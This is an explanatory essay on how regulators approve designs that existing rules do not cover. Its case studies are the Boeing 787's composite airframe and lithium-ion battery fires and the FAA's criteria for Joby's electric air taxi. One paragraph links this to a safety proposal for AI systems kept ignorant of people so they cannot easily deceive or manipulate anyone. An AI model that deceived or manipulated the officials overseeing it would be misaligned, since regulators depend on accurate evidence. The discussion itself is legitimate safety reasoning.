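# Novel designs outside existing codes and the need to reason about regulators' intent

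## What regulators do when no rule fits a design

An airliner, a tall building or a new medicine needs approval from a public authority before the public may use it. The authority usually decides by comparing the design with written standards, such as the airworthiness regulations of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or a city's building code. Those standards are based on experience with earlier products, and their requirements cover the materials, layouts and failures known when they were written. A design that differs enough from earlier ones may face a requirement that makes no sense for it, or no requirement at all.

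A design can fall outside the code without being unsafe. *Getting to Yes*, a 2016 guide for architects by Malinowski and Klein, notes that shopping malls, atriums and pedestrian bridges were all once outside the standard provisions of US building codes. The guide was published by WoodWorks, which promotes timber construction. Codes also lag behind practice. The main US model code comes out every three years and local adoption can take another three or more, so an official may be enforcing a text that is six years old. The gap is currently wide in aviation, where the FAA had certified no electric air taxi as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported that manufacturers' executives had complained at a hearing about missing standards for novel aircraft and an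 opaque approval process.

### How ordinary approval works

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the whole process, including approval of the factory, into seven phases. The part that concerns the design comes down to four steps:

1. The company briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies for a certificate.
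2. The FAA establishes the *certification basis*, the full set of requirements that this particular product must meet.
3. For each requirement, the company proposes a *means of compliance*: the test, analysis or inspection that will show that the aircraft meets it. The FAA decides whether the proposal is technically sound and what result will count as a pass.
4. The company builds prototypes and runs the tests. The FAA inspects the aircraft, oversees the flight tests and, if the design satisfies the whole certification basis, issues the certificate.

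Certifying a new type of aircraft may take five to nine years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The company bears the burden of proof throughout. Section 21.20 of the federal aviation regulations, in *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (eCFR), requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable requirement and to tell the FAA what means it used to do so.

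The FAA's rules for small airplanes clearly separate a requirement from the means of complying with it. In 2016, the agency replaced its prescriptive design rules for these airplanes with rules that state a required result and leave the method open. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, describes a means of compliance under the newer rules as a detailed design standard that "accomplishes the safety intent of the regulation". So even for a fairly conventional airplane, somebody has to judge what the regulation is meant to achieve.

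Companies and the FAA work out the harder questions in documents called issue papers. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), an order to agency staff, describes their function as recording "the negotiation and resolution of certification issues". Before issue papers existed, staff and applicants handled such matters in conversation and by letter, and discovered many disagreements only late in a project.

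Under ordinary approval, section 21.21(b)(1) also allows the FAA to certify an aircraft that does not comply with a particular airworthiness provision, if the failure is "compensated for by factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". This means a new design must be at least as safe as the existing rules make ordinary designs.

### Three legal routes for novelty

**Aviation.** The FAA has two tools for designs that its standards do not cover. The smaller one is the *special condition*, an extra requirement for a "novel or unusual design feature" of a product that otherwise fits the rules. Section 21.16 requires the agency to write whatever standards the product needs to reach "a level of safety equivalent to that established in the regulations". The FAA's order on issue papers describes this as the level established by "the intent of the applicable regulations". Under the same order,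 staff should not use special conditions to tighten the rules for familiar technology. A feature is novel if it goes beyond the state of technology that the rule writers foresaw, so any argument about novelty depends on the history of the rule. The FAA publishes each proposed special condition for comment, and the final version becomes part of the certification basis for that product alone. One example is the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries.

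Some aircraft are too unusual to certify by modifying one existing set of rules. Section 21.17(b) covers gliders, airships and "other nonconventional aircraft" for which the FAA has issued no airworthiness standards. The agency assembles an entire certification basis for these aircraft, known as *special class criteria*. It uses whatever portions of the existing rules for airplanes, helicopters, engines and propellers it considers appropriate, and adds criteria that it finds "provide an equivalent level of safety to those parts". The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) set out such a basis for Joby's electric air taxi.

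Neither section gives a way to measure equivalence, so the applicant and the FAA have to work out which hazards the old rules controlled, how well they controlled them, and what would control the same hazards equally well in a machine that works differently. For special class criteria, they also have to choose which rules to compare against, because the rules for airplanes and helicopters differ and "equivalent" might refer to either.

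Most US cities and states base their building law on the International Building Code, a model text from a private body, the International Code Council. Its *alternative-materials provision* (section 104.11 for many years, and section 104.2.3 in the 2024 edition) states that the code is "not intended to prevent the installation of any material" or to prohibit any design it does not prescribe, provided that the local building official has approved the alternative. *Mass Timber Task Force* (2024), from the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services, reprints the older text in full. Under that text, an alternative must comply "with the intent of the provisions of this code" and be "not less than the equivalent of that prescribed" in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety.

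Malinowski and Klein note that the code defines only one of those six terms, fire resistance. The others are subjective, and the official has the final say on them. According to Banks in *2024 International Building Code® Updates*, the 2024 edition replaced "fire resistance" with the broader term "fire safety" because equivalence in a fire involves more than how many hours a wall can resist it. An applicant normally has to identify the relevant section of the code, analyse its intent, give reasons for departing from the literal text, and explain how the alternative meets or exceeds that intent. An official who rejects the alternative must give reasons in writing.

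US law forbids a company to distribute a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, but the evidence for approval comes mostly from giving the drug to people. A company can gather that evidence by filing an investigational new drug application. Under the FDA's regulations (21 CFR part 312), the company submits its laboratory and animal results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a plan for treating patients. Treatment may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The grounds for a hold include "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury" to patients and too little information in the application for the agency to assess the risk.

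This test differs in kind from the aviation and building tests because the FDA weighs the drug's risk against the disease and the prospect of benefit, rather than comparing its safety with that of older drugs. Requiring equal safety would be strange when the patient will otherwise die. If the application succeeds, the drug is still unapproved, so the sponsor may treat the patients in the plan but may not market the drug.

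### Four things a designer may need to know

A designer on any of these routes may need to know up to four things: the text of the rules, their purpose, the evidence that the regulator will accept, and the regulator's practice. A limit on building height shows how these can differ.

The 2024 code defines a high-rise as a building with an occupied floor or occupied roof "more than 75 feet above the lowest level of fire department vehicle access", as quoted in Thomas's *2024 IBC Update*. The code allows such buildings but requires extra features, including standby power and a command centre for firefighters. Suppose an architect has a block of flats with its top floor at 80 feet and wants the official to accept a substitute for one of those features.

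The architect now needs to know what harm the line is meant to prevent. The National Fire Sprinkler Association's *Does Your Structure Measure up to a High-Rise Building?* (2020) gives two explanations. One is that most fire departments' equipment can fight a fire from outside only up to about 75 feet, so crews must fight anything higher from inside the building. The other is that 75 feet is about the greatest height from which everyone can get out in a reasonable time. The association's *Above the Level of Fire Department Pumping Capabilities* (2021) attributes the line largely to the reach of ladders. If the concern is reach, a city with taller ladder trucks has less reason to insist on the feature, and an extra staircase does little to help. If the concern is evacuation, the staircase may be enough on its own, and the reach of the trucks hardly matters.

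Suppose the architect settles on evacuation and has a computer simulation showing that the building empties quickly. Even a correct simulation may fall short of *accepted evidence*, the kind and amount of proof that the official will take as sufficient. Under the 2024 text, the official may demand physical tests at a scale "sufficient to predict performance of the end use configuration", and a report from an independent reviewer whom the official has approved. Where no recognised test exists, the official approves the test procedure.

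*Practice* is how the agency and its staff actually decide. Some of it is on record. For example, the Indiana State Building Commissioner decided in *How to measure height above lowest level of fire department vehicle access* that a related 30-foot limit runs from the ground on which the fire truck stands, not from the floor at which firefighters enter. Much of the rest is harder to find out. Portland keeps a searchable database of past requests for alternatives, but Malinowski and Klein warn that in many places only the firms that made a request are likely to know it exists, and that an approval in one case creates no entitlement in the next. They add that officials tend towards "no" because it is the conservative answer, and that an applicant who presents a solution as the official's own idea may make approval less likely. The FAA acknowledges in its order on issue papers that staff may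 treat a matter as routine when an experienced company raises it and as a significant issue when a newcomer does.

### What "intent" can mean

The building code and the FAA's order both use the word "intent", which can mean either the purpose of a rule or what particular people want. A rule's purpose can be explained without mentioning anyone's state of mind. For example, a wall must resist fire for an hour so that a fire next door does not spread. In the second sense, intent is what either the rule's drafters or the official reviewing the application wants.

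Legal philosophers' standard example of the first sense is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. H. L. A. Hart introduced it in 1958 and argued that the rule plainly covers cars but leaves judges to decide about bicycles and roller skates. Lon Fuller replied with the case of a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but nobody can say whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for.

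The Administrative Procedure Act (5 USC 553(c)) requires a federal agency that makes a rule by the usual notice-and-comment procedure to publish with it a "concise general statement" of its "basis and purpose". Kevin Stack, a scholar of administrative law, argued in "Interpreting Regulations" (2012) that courts should use these statements to interpret regulations, choosing readings that the text permits and that fit the purposes the agency gave. His case rests partly on a contrast with statutes. Judges have reason to distrust committee reports and speeches as a guide to a statute's purpose, because the legislature votes only on the text of the bill, whereas an agency is legally required to issue its statement with the rule.

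A designer who follows Stack's method reads documents instead of guessing at anyone's wishes. But a statement from decades ago may not mention the hazard that a new design raises. The Act also binds only federal agencies, so the International Code Council has no such duty, which may be part of why two explanations of the 75-foot line can both circulate.

In one of Malinowski and Klein's cases, the applicants argued from the purpose of a rule. A parking garage stood 8 feet from the edge of a railway corridor, but its open sides needed at least 10 feet of separation from the property line. If the garage had faced a street, the code would have measured to the middle of the street, on the assumption that streets stay clear of buildings. The applicants argued that a corridor 95 feet wide with four busy tracks would stay just as clear, and asked the official to measure to its centre. That argument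 did not depend on who the official was. But they also pointed to the garage's extra headroom, which would help to disperse hot gases, and added a fire alarm linked to a remote monitoring station. The official approved the request. The guide is a selection of successful requests, and it is not clear from it whether the argument from purpose would have been enough without the headroom and alarm.

The same guide advises applicants to think like a building official rather than a designer, setting aside cost, looks and schedule and considering only public safety. Applicants who do this are reasoning about the office rather than the person holding it, which falls somewhere between the two senses of intent. The individual official still matters, because building officials have the legal authority to determine the code's intent and can overrule an applicant who has understood its purpose correctly.

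The distinction has become relevant to AI because some researchers want to build systems that are highly capable in technical fields but know nothing about people, hoping that this would leave them poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate anyone. Such a system might be able to design an aircraft or a reactor that wins approval if understanding hazards and published purposes is enough to satisfy a regulator. If approval depends on predicting what particular officials will accept, human colleagues would have to do that part, or the system would have to learn some of what its builders meant to keep from it. Judging what evidence a regulator will accept can require both kinds of knowledge, because some of the criteria are in published guidance and others depend on the individual official.

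## The Boeing 787: a carbon-fibre airframe and a new kind of battery

Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 787-8 in March 2003 and received it in August 2011. The 787 is a twin-engine, twin-aisle jet that seats up to 381 passengers. Much of it fitted the FAA's ordinary rules for large airliners (part 25 of the federal aviation regulations), but several features did not, including the airframe and the batteries. Boeing built the fuselage and wings mainly from carbon-fibre composite, a plastic stiffened with carbon fibres, instead of the aluminium used in earlier airliners. It also chose lithium-ion technology for the airplane's two largest batteries, which no manufacturer of large airliners had done before.

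The FAA covered both the 787's carbon-fibre airframe and its new kind of battery with special conditions, the extra requirements it writes for novel features of a single product. It wrote them all in much the same way, by working out what the existing rules protected people from and whether people would still be protected with the new material or battery. This revealed gaps in the airframe rules that had not mattered before, and led to nine sensible requirements for the battery. The FAA accepted that Boeing had met all nine, but two batteries overheated within nine days of each other in January 2013.

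### Crash behaviour

Aviation rules tend to follow accidents. When a part fails, the FAA writes a requirement for it, and a part that has never given trouble may have none. The rules can therefore depend on *unstated assumptions*, properties that no rule required because older designs always had them. Aluminium gave airliners several such properties.

Part 25 had no requirement for how the airplane as a whole behaves when it hits the ground, but it did have one for seats. The FAA had added the seat rule after studying accidents and running crash tests. The airframes in those tests performed acceptably, so the agency set no requirement for them. The rule therefore requires seats to withstand roughly the jolt that a metal airframe passes on to them. Composite may differ from metal in how far it stretches, how stiff it is, how it breaks and how much energy it absorbs. A composite airplane could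 have met the seat rule and still protected its passengers less well in a crash than a metal one.

The FAA found this gap through a routine check, because its staff review each new model for features that might change how the airframe behaves in a crash. The agency described the missing standard as a level of safety "implicitly assumed in the existing regulations". Under the special condition it issued in September 2007, Boeing had to show that the 787 would protect people about as well as existing wide-body airliners of similar size, at vertical speeds of up to 30 feet per second. The comparison covered four things:

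- Seats, overhead bins and other heavy items must stay attached.
- The forces on occupants must be in line with the seat rule or with a comparable airliner.
- The cabin must keep enough space around people for them to survive.
- The escape routes must remain usable.

The figure of 30 feet per second came from crashes and tests in which most occupants survived, or would have survived, descents at up to that speed. Most of the data came from single-aisle airplanes, so the figure was a reasonable choice for the 787 rather than a measured limit.

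Two members of the public wanted the FAA to specify how Boeing should prove this. One proposed dropping a section of fuselage onto concrete from 14 feet and comparing the result with a 737 section that had gone through an FAA-sponsored drop test in 2000. The FAA declined, saying that other combinations of tests and analysis could yield more data than a single drop, and that finding a method was the applicant's job. The published document therefore set out what Boeing had to achieve, and left Boeing and the FAA to agree on what evidence would be acceptable. The other commenter wanted a test that included forward speed. The FAA rejected this because deformation, mass and friction govern a forward impact, and the change of material did not alter them much.

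### Fire under the wing

After a survivable crash, passengers may have to escape while spilled fuel burns underneath a wing that holds more fuel. Part 25 did not say how long the wing had to last. In its special condition on wing fires, the FAA (2007) explained why aluminium wings had managed without such a rule:

- Aluminium conducts heat well, so the fuel in the tank draws heat away from the skin and no hot spots develop.
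- The vapour above the fuel soon becomes too concentrated to burn, which makes an explosion unlikely before the fire gets through the skin.
- The metal and the fuel together absorb so much heat that the wing usually outlasts the evacuation.

The FAA's own fire tests from the 1970s supported this, as did a service record in which ground fires had rarely made fuel tanks explode. The FAA had no such record for composite wings, which conduct heat differently. It therefore required Boeing to show that the wing and tanks could endure a pool of burning fuel for at least five minutes, whether the tanks were nearly empty, full, or at any other fuel load that might be critical.

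The FAA chose five minutes partly because studies of past accidents indicated that keeping a fire out of the fuselage for about that long could save significantly more people. It saw little benefit in a wing that lasted longer, since by then the fire would have affected the rest of the airplane. The agency also cited its guidance on fire-resistant materials, which uses a five-minute test. Airbus objected that this guidance deals with individual elements, not a whole tank. The FAA agreed but applied it to the whole tank anyway, because earlier tanks were made of a metal that already counted as fire resistant.

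Another fire rule required designers to minimise flammable vapour in fuel tanks. The word "minimise" did not give Boeing a specific target, but the FAA's accompanying statement did, by describing the intended level as that of an unheated aluminium wing tank. The 787's composite tanks could not reach this level unaided, so Boeing proposed a system that feeds nitrogen-enriched air into them.

### Tyre debris

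The FAA's guidance reflected the assumption about debris. In Honolulu, a tyre burst on a Boeing 747 and a piece of it went through the cover of an access hole in a fuel tank. The passengers slid down the emergency chutes into pools of fuel, which did not ignite. Later, in Manchester, engine debris pierced an access cover on a Boeing 737. The FAA responded with a rule that access covers must resist tyre and engine debris. It wrote no rule for the wing skin around them, because experience suggested that aluminium skin was strong enough. Its guidance told manufacturers that the covers "need not be more impact resistant than the contiguous tank structure", which makes sense only if that structure is already strong.

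An accident to the supersonic Concorde in 2000 showed that debris can rupture a fuel tank without penetrating it. A piece of tyre struck the tank, the impact sent a pressure wave through the fuel, and the tank ruptured. When the FAA proposed its special condition for the 787, it said that Concorde's skin was titanium and much thinner than an ordinary airliner's. Airbus replied that the skin was aluminium. The FAA thanked Airbus but said the correction made no difference to the requirement. The correction does make the assumption more precise, because it shows that ordinary airliners had relied on the thickness of their aluminium skin as well as on the metal itself.

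The FAA turned the assumption into a numerical requirement. Boeing had to assume a fragment with 1 percent of the tyre's mass, thrown off at the tread's take-off speed, with its load spread over an area equal to 1.5 percent of the tread. The impact could not cause a running or dripping leak, or one that wetted more than 6 inches of the surface within 15 minutes after the surface was wiped dry. The condition expressly covered ruptures from pressure waves. Since thick aluminium also tolerates larger fragments, the FAA added that any leak caused by a larger fragment must not send hazardous amounts of fuel into the engines, the auxiliary power unit or the cabin air supply.

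### What the FAA said about aluminium later

The FAA repeated the five-minute requirement in its 2014 special condition for the Airbus A350, the next large airliner with composite wings. It said there that it had considered aluminium's "inherent capability" to resist fire when developing its regulations. Under the federal definition, a sheet or structural part is "fire resistant" if it withstands heat at least as well as aluminium alloy would, so an aluminium wing met the standard almost automatically. The definition gives no thickness or temperature, but the FAA later supplied a test for other materials, five minutes in a flame at 2,000°F.

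The same document describes a disagreement between the FAA and European regulators that began before the 787. While the two sides were trying to align their rules on access panels, European officials objected that the FAA required fire-resistant panels in a wing that did not itself have to be fire resistant. The FAA wanted to keep the panel requirement and eventually add one for the wing skin. Both sides accepted that aluminium wings were safe enough, and as of 2014 neither had taken the matter further.

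An engineer could have worked out most of the missing requirement from the properties of aluminium, the accident record and the published guidance. Knowing that the FAA wanted a rule on wing skin would have helped an applicant guess what the agency would require, but nobody needed to know that to design a wing that survives a fire.

### Nine conditions for a battery

The 787 has two lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each weighing about 62 pounds. The main battery powers selected electrical equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Each battery contains eight cells. In each cell, a thin plastic separator keeps two electrodes apart in a flammable liquid called the electrolyte. If the electrodes come into contact through the separator, the cell has an internal short circuit and heats up. Above a certain temperature, chemical reactions in the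 cell release still more heat, which can lead to uncontrolled heating known as thermal runaway.

The FAA began with the history of its battery rules. The basic rules dated from 1965 and reworded older ones. Nickel-cadmium batteries then became common in small airplanes, fires and failures increased, and in 1977 and 1978 the agency added two paragraphs on their use in large airliners. Because the rules had already proved inadequate for one new battery chemistry, the FAA had good reason to check whether they were adequate for the 787's.

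The FAA drew on the experience of the mobile-phone and electric-car industries and listed three problems with lithium-ion batteries: overcharging, discharging too far, and flammable contents. The third problem exposed another unstated assumption, that a battery's electrolyte would not burn. Part 25 has a rule on fire protection wherever flammable fluid might leak, but the FAA had never applied it to airliner batteries because the electrolytes in lead-acid and nickel-cadmium batteries are not flammable.

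The special condition of 2007 contained nine requirements:

1. Cells must stay at safe temperatures and pressures during any foreseeable charging or discharging, and during all but extremely remote failures of the charging or monitoring system.
2. The battery's design "must preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".
3. Explosive or toxic gases must not build up to hazardous amounts in the airplane.
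4. The installation must meet the rule on flammable fluids.
5. Leaking corrosive fluids or gases must not cause serious damage to nearby structure or equipment.
6. The heat from a short circuit, in the whole battery or in individual cells, must not endanger the structure or essential systems.
7. A system must control the charging rate automatically and disconnect the battery if it overheats or fails.
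8. The crew must get a warning when a battery needed for safe operation is too low on charge.
9. Maintenance instructions must cover capacity checks and the storage of spares.

These requirements cover what later went wrong. Condition 2 prohibits runaway from any cause, and condition 6 mentions short circuits in individual cells. But the FAA's explanation focused on overcharging as the main cause of runaway. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) also points out that the FAA had reused all nine conditions from the Airbus A380, whose lithium-ion batteries powered emergency lights and differed from the 787's in layout and capacity. The FAA had written that runaway from overcharging becomes more severe as batteries get larger.

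### How condition 2 failed

To show that a battery cannot go into runaway, a designer needs to know everything that could start it. At a hearing in April 2013, representatives of Boeing and the FAA testified that during certification they had believed only overcharging could cause an uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. They also said that they had considered condition 2 relevant only to failures that ended in smoke and fire. Their testimony appears in *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

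The belief had some evidence behind it. The Japan Transport Safety Board reports that when GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery, deliberately overcharged a single cell, a flame like a blowtorch's melted through the battery box. Boeing therefore directed its main fire-prevention effort at overcharging, with a target of less than one such event in a billion flight hours.

The evidence on internal short circuits was much thinner. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged prototype battery. The cell heated up and released smoke. The neighbouring cells got warmer but did not vent (burst open and release their contents). Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay within one cell and produce only smoke, which the airplane's ventilation could handle. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), its final report on the Boston fire,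 lists problems with relying on this test. GS Yuasa had not electrically grounded the battery case, although it is grounded on the airplane. The battery was well below its maximum operating temperature of 70°C, and its design was not the final one. Boeing and its suppliers said there had been other nail tests, but the investigators had no records of them.

There was also a warning that same month, when a development battery that had been in use for about 14 months caught fire at the company making the 787's battery charger. Investigators never established the cause, but they suspected an internal short circuit followed by the overcharging of at least one other cell. Boeing's suppliers responded by adding protection against abnormal charging. This was a reasonable precaution, but it addressed overcharging, which everyone already accepted as a hazard, and not the suspected internal short circuit.

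On 8 January 2007, the FAA approved a revised certification plan for the electrical system that did not include an internal short-circuit test. According to the Japanese investigators, Boeing had proposed omitting the test based on the nail test and the reliability of similar cells, and the FAA had accepted. Yet in March 2006, an FAA issue paper had recorded Boeing's statement that its planned tests would show the design removed the possibility of internal short-circuit failures. The FAA issued the final special condition in September 2007, eight months after approving the plan.

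In July 2009 another battery vented during a test of the whole electrical system. Boeing and its suppliers attributed this to an internal short circuit. Only one cell failed, and a Boeing witness later cited the event as evidence that failures did not spread. The NTSB rejected this reasoning because the test was not designed to find out whether a failure would spread.

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and saw two small flames at the front of the auxiliary power unit's battery. The airplane had flown for only 169 hours. One cell had short-circuited internally and gone into thermal runaway, which spread to the other seven. The passengers had already left, and one firefighter had minor injuries. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the airplane climbed through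 32,000 feet. The crew landed at Takamatsu, where four passengers suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. The FAA then grounded the US fleet.

### The tests after the fires

Japanese and American investigators repeated the nail test under different conditions, the Japanese in November 2013 and the Americans in March 2014.

| Test | Case grounded? | Temperature at start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
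| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of the equipment bay in flight | One cell vented |
| Japan Transport Safety Board, 2013 | Yes | 70°C | Four cells vented before the team stopped the test |
| Japan Transport Safety Board, 2013 | Yes | 30°C | All eight cells vented within 46 minutes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board, 2013 | No | 30°C | One cell vented |
| NTSB, 2014 | Yes | 11–14°C | One cell vented, with electrical arcing to the battery case |
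| NTSB, 2014 | No | 70°C | All eight cells vented |

The Japanese board mostly blamed the missing ground wire. In its account, the punctured cell swelled until it touched a metal bar in the grounded case, and the resulting large current caused arcing that helped to spread the heat. The American results do not fit a simple version of this account, because the grounded battery arced without spreading the failure and the hot ungrounded one spread it without arcing. Temperature evidently matters too. Each combination was tried only once, and the board traced the flames in its own tests to the test equipment. Still, the six results together show that one mild outcome under one set of conditions could not support a general claim that runaway stays in one cell.

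Neither investigation established why the cells had short-circuited. The NTSB found that GS Yuasa's manufacturing process could leave wrinkles and metal debris in the cells. The Japanese board suspected the cold, because the failures had all happened in January.

### The predicted failure rate

Boeing had also estimated that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours (1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour). By the time of the Takamatsu failure, the 787 fleet had flown about 50,000 hours and had two such events. The Japan Transport Safety Board put the observed rate at 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 400 times the prediction. Two events make a small sample, but if the prediction had been right, the chance of seeing two so soon would have been less than 1 in 10,000. A third battery failed at Narita in January 2014, before the fleet had flown 250,000 hours.

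The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had made, none of which had reportedly failed. A record with no failures does not imply a failure rate of zero, so GS Yuasa used a method based on the Poisson distribution. With no failures in T hours of use, the usual upper limit on the rate is −ln(1 − C)/T, where C is the chosen confidence level. GS Yuasa used 60 percent, and the Japanese board said that it should have used 90 or 95. That criticism is fair but explains little of the error, because the estimate was too low by a factor of about 400 and going from 60 to 95 percent would have raised it by a factor of only about 3.3.

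The larger problem was applying the record of industrial cells to an airliner at all. The active materials in the two kinds of cell were not identical, and the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing their uses or operating environments. It mentioned changes in altitude as one stress that only the airplane's cells would experience.

### From purpose to test

Engineers use *traceability* to mean a recorded link between one step of a development and the next. For condition 2, a traceable record would have linked the purpose (no runaway) to the possible causes of runaway, then to the assumption that a short circuit stays in one cell, the evidence for that assumption, a requirement in the battery's specification, and a test. The NTSB found that none of the documents Boeing and the FAA had agreed on connected each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions, requirements and results.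 Boeing's specification had no requirement for how the battery should perform with one cell in runaway, so nobody was looking for a test of it, and its absence was easy to miss. The NTSB concluded that unclear traceability had "likely contributed" to the FAA's failure to see the need for a runaway test.

The two investigations differ somewhat on how much the FAA knew. According to the Japanese report, the FAA heard about the nail test at a briefing. The NTSB found no discussion of the assumption that thermal runaway would not spread in the available minutes of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA. Both can be true if the result came up once and nobody recorded what depended on it. With a written record, a reviewer could have seen that a claim about a potentially catastrophic hazard rested largely on one nail test. That would not have guaranteed a different decision, since the reviewers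 shared the belief that made the test look unnecessary.

Boeing and the FAA had agreed on a requirement with the right purpose, but both misunderstood the physics of the battery cells. Understanding the FAA better would not have helped Boeing, because the FAA had already accepted Boeing's evidence. FAA staff had relied mainly on Boeing's expertise to define the tests. Some people outside aviation had the missing knowledge. By 2000, according to the NTSB, researchers on a government-backed programme for car batteries had found that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway, which could spread from cell to cell.

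The airframe conditions were less exposed to this kind of error. Their benchmark was aluminium structures with decades of tests and accidents behind them, so Boeing and the FAA could compare results without a complete theory of how structures fail. Condition 2 had no such benchmark and required that something never happen, which Boeing could show only by knowing everything that might cause it.

A joint FAA and Boeing team reported in March 2014 that the 787 "met its intended safety level" and that both organisations had effective processes for finding and correcting problems. Eight months later, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and that the FAA had failed to notice this. The NTSB's account is more convincing on the battery, given its failure rate and that Boeing had to redesign it.

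### The redesign and the requirements that followed

Boeing redesigned the battery in a way that did not depend on finding out why a cell might fail. It reduced the chance of a failure by narrowing the battery's voltage range and changing how GS Yuasa made and tested the cells. It put more insulation between the cells to keep a failure from spreading. In case these measures failed, it put the whole battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to carry heat and gas out of the airplane. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013 and required them before US-operated 787s could return to service.

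In May 2014, the NTSB recommended a test for every new aircraft design with a permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion battery. The manufacturer would force one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it is on the aircraft and under the conditions likely to produce the worst result, and would have to show that the installation contained the effects. The NTSB also wanted independent experts to advise the FAA on new technology from early in a project.

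The runaway test is hard to specify. The NTSB tried three ways of short-circuiting a 787 cell (pressing on it, driving in a nail and heating it with a pad), and the peak temperature measured at the same spot on the case ranged from about 240°C to 375°C. A manufacturer could therefore pass or fail depending on the method, and experts had not agreed on which method best represents a real failure.

The FAA replied in August 2014 that it was working with an industry committee to add a single-cell runaway test to the aviation standard for lithium batteries. In the meantime, it would use issue papers to tell each new applicant which tests and analyses it would accept. It was also reviewing batteries it had already approved. The NTSB welcomed the plan but worried that the standard, which covers the battery by itself, might still miss hazards that arise only once the battery is connected to an airplane.

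## The Joby air taxi: criteria written for one aircraft

Joby Aviation's JAS4-1 is an electric air taxi for a pilot and four passengers. It weighs up to 4,800 pounds at take-off and has a wing, a V-shaped tail and six electric engines, each turning a five-bladed propeller. The engines tilt upwards for take-off and landing, when the propellers hold the aircraft up as a helicopter's rotor does, and forwards for cruise, when the wing carries the weight. Under US regulations, this kind of aircraft is a *powered-lift*.

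The FAA could start from the airliner rules for the Boeing 787, but it had less to build on for Joby's JAS4-1. The rules for small airplanes are written for aircraft whose engines push them forwards while the wing provides lift and the control surfaces steer. On the JAS4-1, the propellers provide thrust, lift and steering, and a computer coordinates them with the control surfaces. The helicopter rules cover vertical flight but not cruising on a wing. During the transition between the two, the propellers and the wing share the weight, and the air may flow around the aircraft in a way that neither an airplane nor a helicopter experiences. In its proposed criteria (Federal Register, 2022), the FAA concluded that existing standards did not adequately represent the resulting forces on the structure.

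### The change of route in 2022

Joby applied for a type certificate on 2 November 2018. In 2020, it agreed with the FAA on a certification basis that treated the aircraft as a small airplane with special conditions for its novel features. In spring 2022, the FAA dropped this approach for winged air taxis and decided to write special class criteria instead. It published its proposal for Joby's aircraft that November. Forty-six parties commented, including Airbus, the Air Line Pilots Association, several of Joby's competitors and the aviation authorities of Europe, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Japan and China. The FAA issued the final criteria in March 2024.

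The regulations did not require the change, because the JAS4-1 arguably qualified for either route. It has a wing and cruises like an airplane, but it is also a powered-lift, a category the FAA had defined more than 20 years earlier without ever writing airworthiness standards for it.

In 2023, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, reported that the agency had made limited progress for more than four years in deciding which certification route to use. The auditors attributed this to the missing standards, "significant internal debates" and a lack of consensus. Revolution.Aero's *DoT audit reports friction within FAA over eVTOL certification pathways* adds that some employees objected to management's insistence on moving away from the powered-lift classification, that morale declined, and that the impasse held up work on operating rules until spring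 2022. The Air Current, an aviation news service, dates the end of the dispute to April 2022. Aviation Week's *FAA Releases Regulation For Powered-Lift Aircraft* reports that the new policy surprised developers when they learned of it in May.

The FAA accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations but objected to their account. It had said in 2022 that its process for certifying the aircraft themselves had not changed, that developers' existing work remained valid, and that the new approach should not delay them. The published criteria largely support the agency on the engineering. They include many of the small-airplane rules unchanged and others with light edits, so most of Joby's work to meet the earlier basis was probably still useful.

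The change mattered more for pilots and operators. A licence to fly airplanes does not cover powered-lift, and the FAA had no complete set of rules for training powered-lift pilots or for running an air taxi service with such aircraft. It therefore had to write an 800-page regulation, which applies for ten years so that the agency can adjust it based on flight data.

An engineer who understood every hazard of a tilting-engine aircraft could not have predicted from that knowledge that the FAA would change the certification route, or when. The decision depended on the FAA's practice, particularly a disagreement between its managers and staff. Someone with good contacts inside the FAA might have predicted it, but the industry's surprise suggests that few people did.

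### Landing without power

The FAA could adopt some existing rules in the special class criteria almost unchanged, using a short definition that replaces "airplane" or "rotorcraft" with "aircraft". Other rules depended on how airplanes or helicopters work, so the FAA had to identify their purpose and write new criteria that served it.

The rules on loss of power are an example. An airplane whose engine stops can glide, and a helicopter can autorotate. In autorotation, air flowing up through the rotor during the descent keeps the blades turning, so the pilot can slow the aircraft and steer it. The small-airplane rules include a requirement for gliding and the helicopter rules include one for autorotation, but some powered-lift aircraft can do neither. The FAA therefore looked for what the two manoeuvres have in common and concluded that both keep the aircraft's forward and downward speed to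 a minimum while leaving the pilot able to steer towards a landing place.

The agency turned this into a new requirement for a *controlled emergency landing*. The aircraft must let the pilot "choose the direction and area of touchdown" and must reasonably protect the people on board from serious injury, though it may suffer some damage. Joby can meet the requirement by gliding, autorotation or "an equivalent means".

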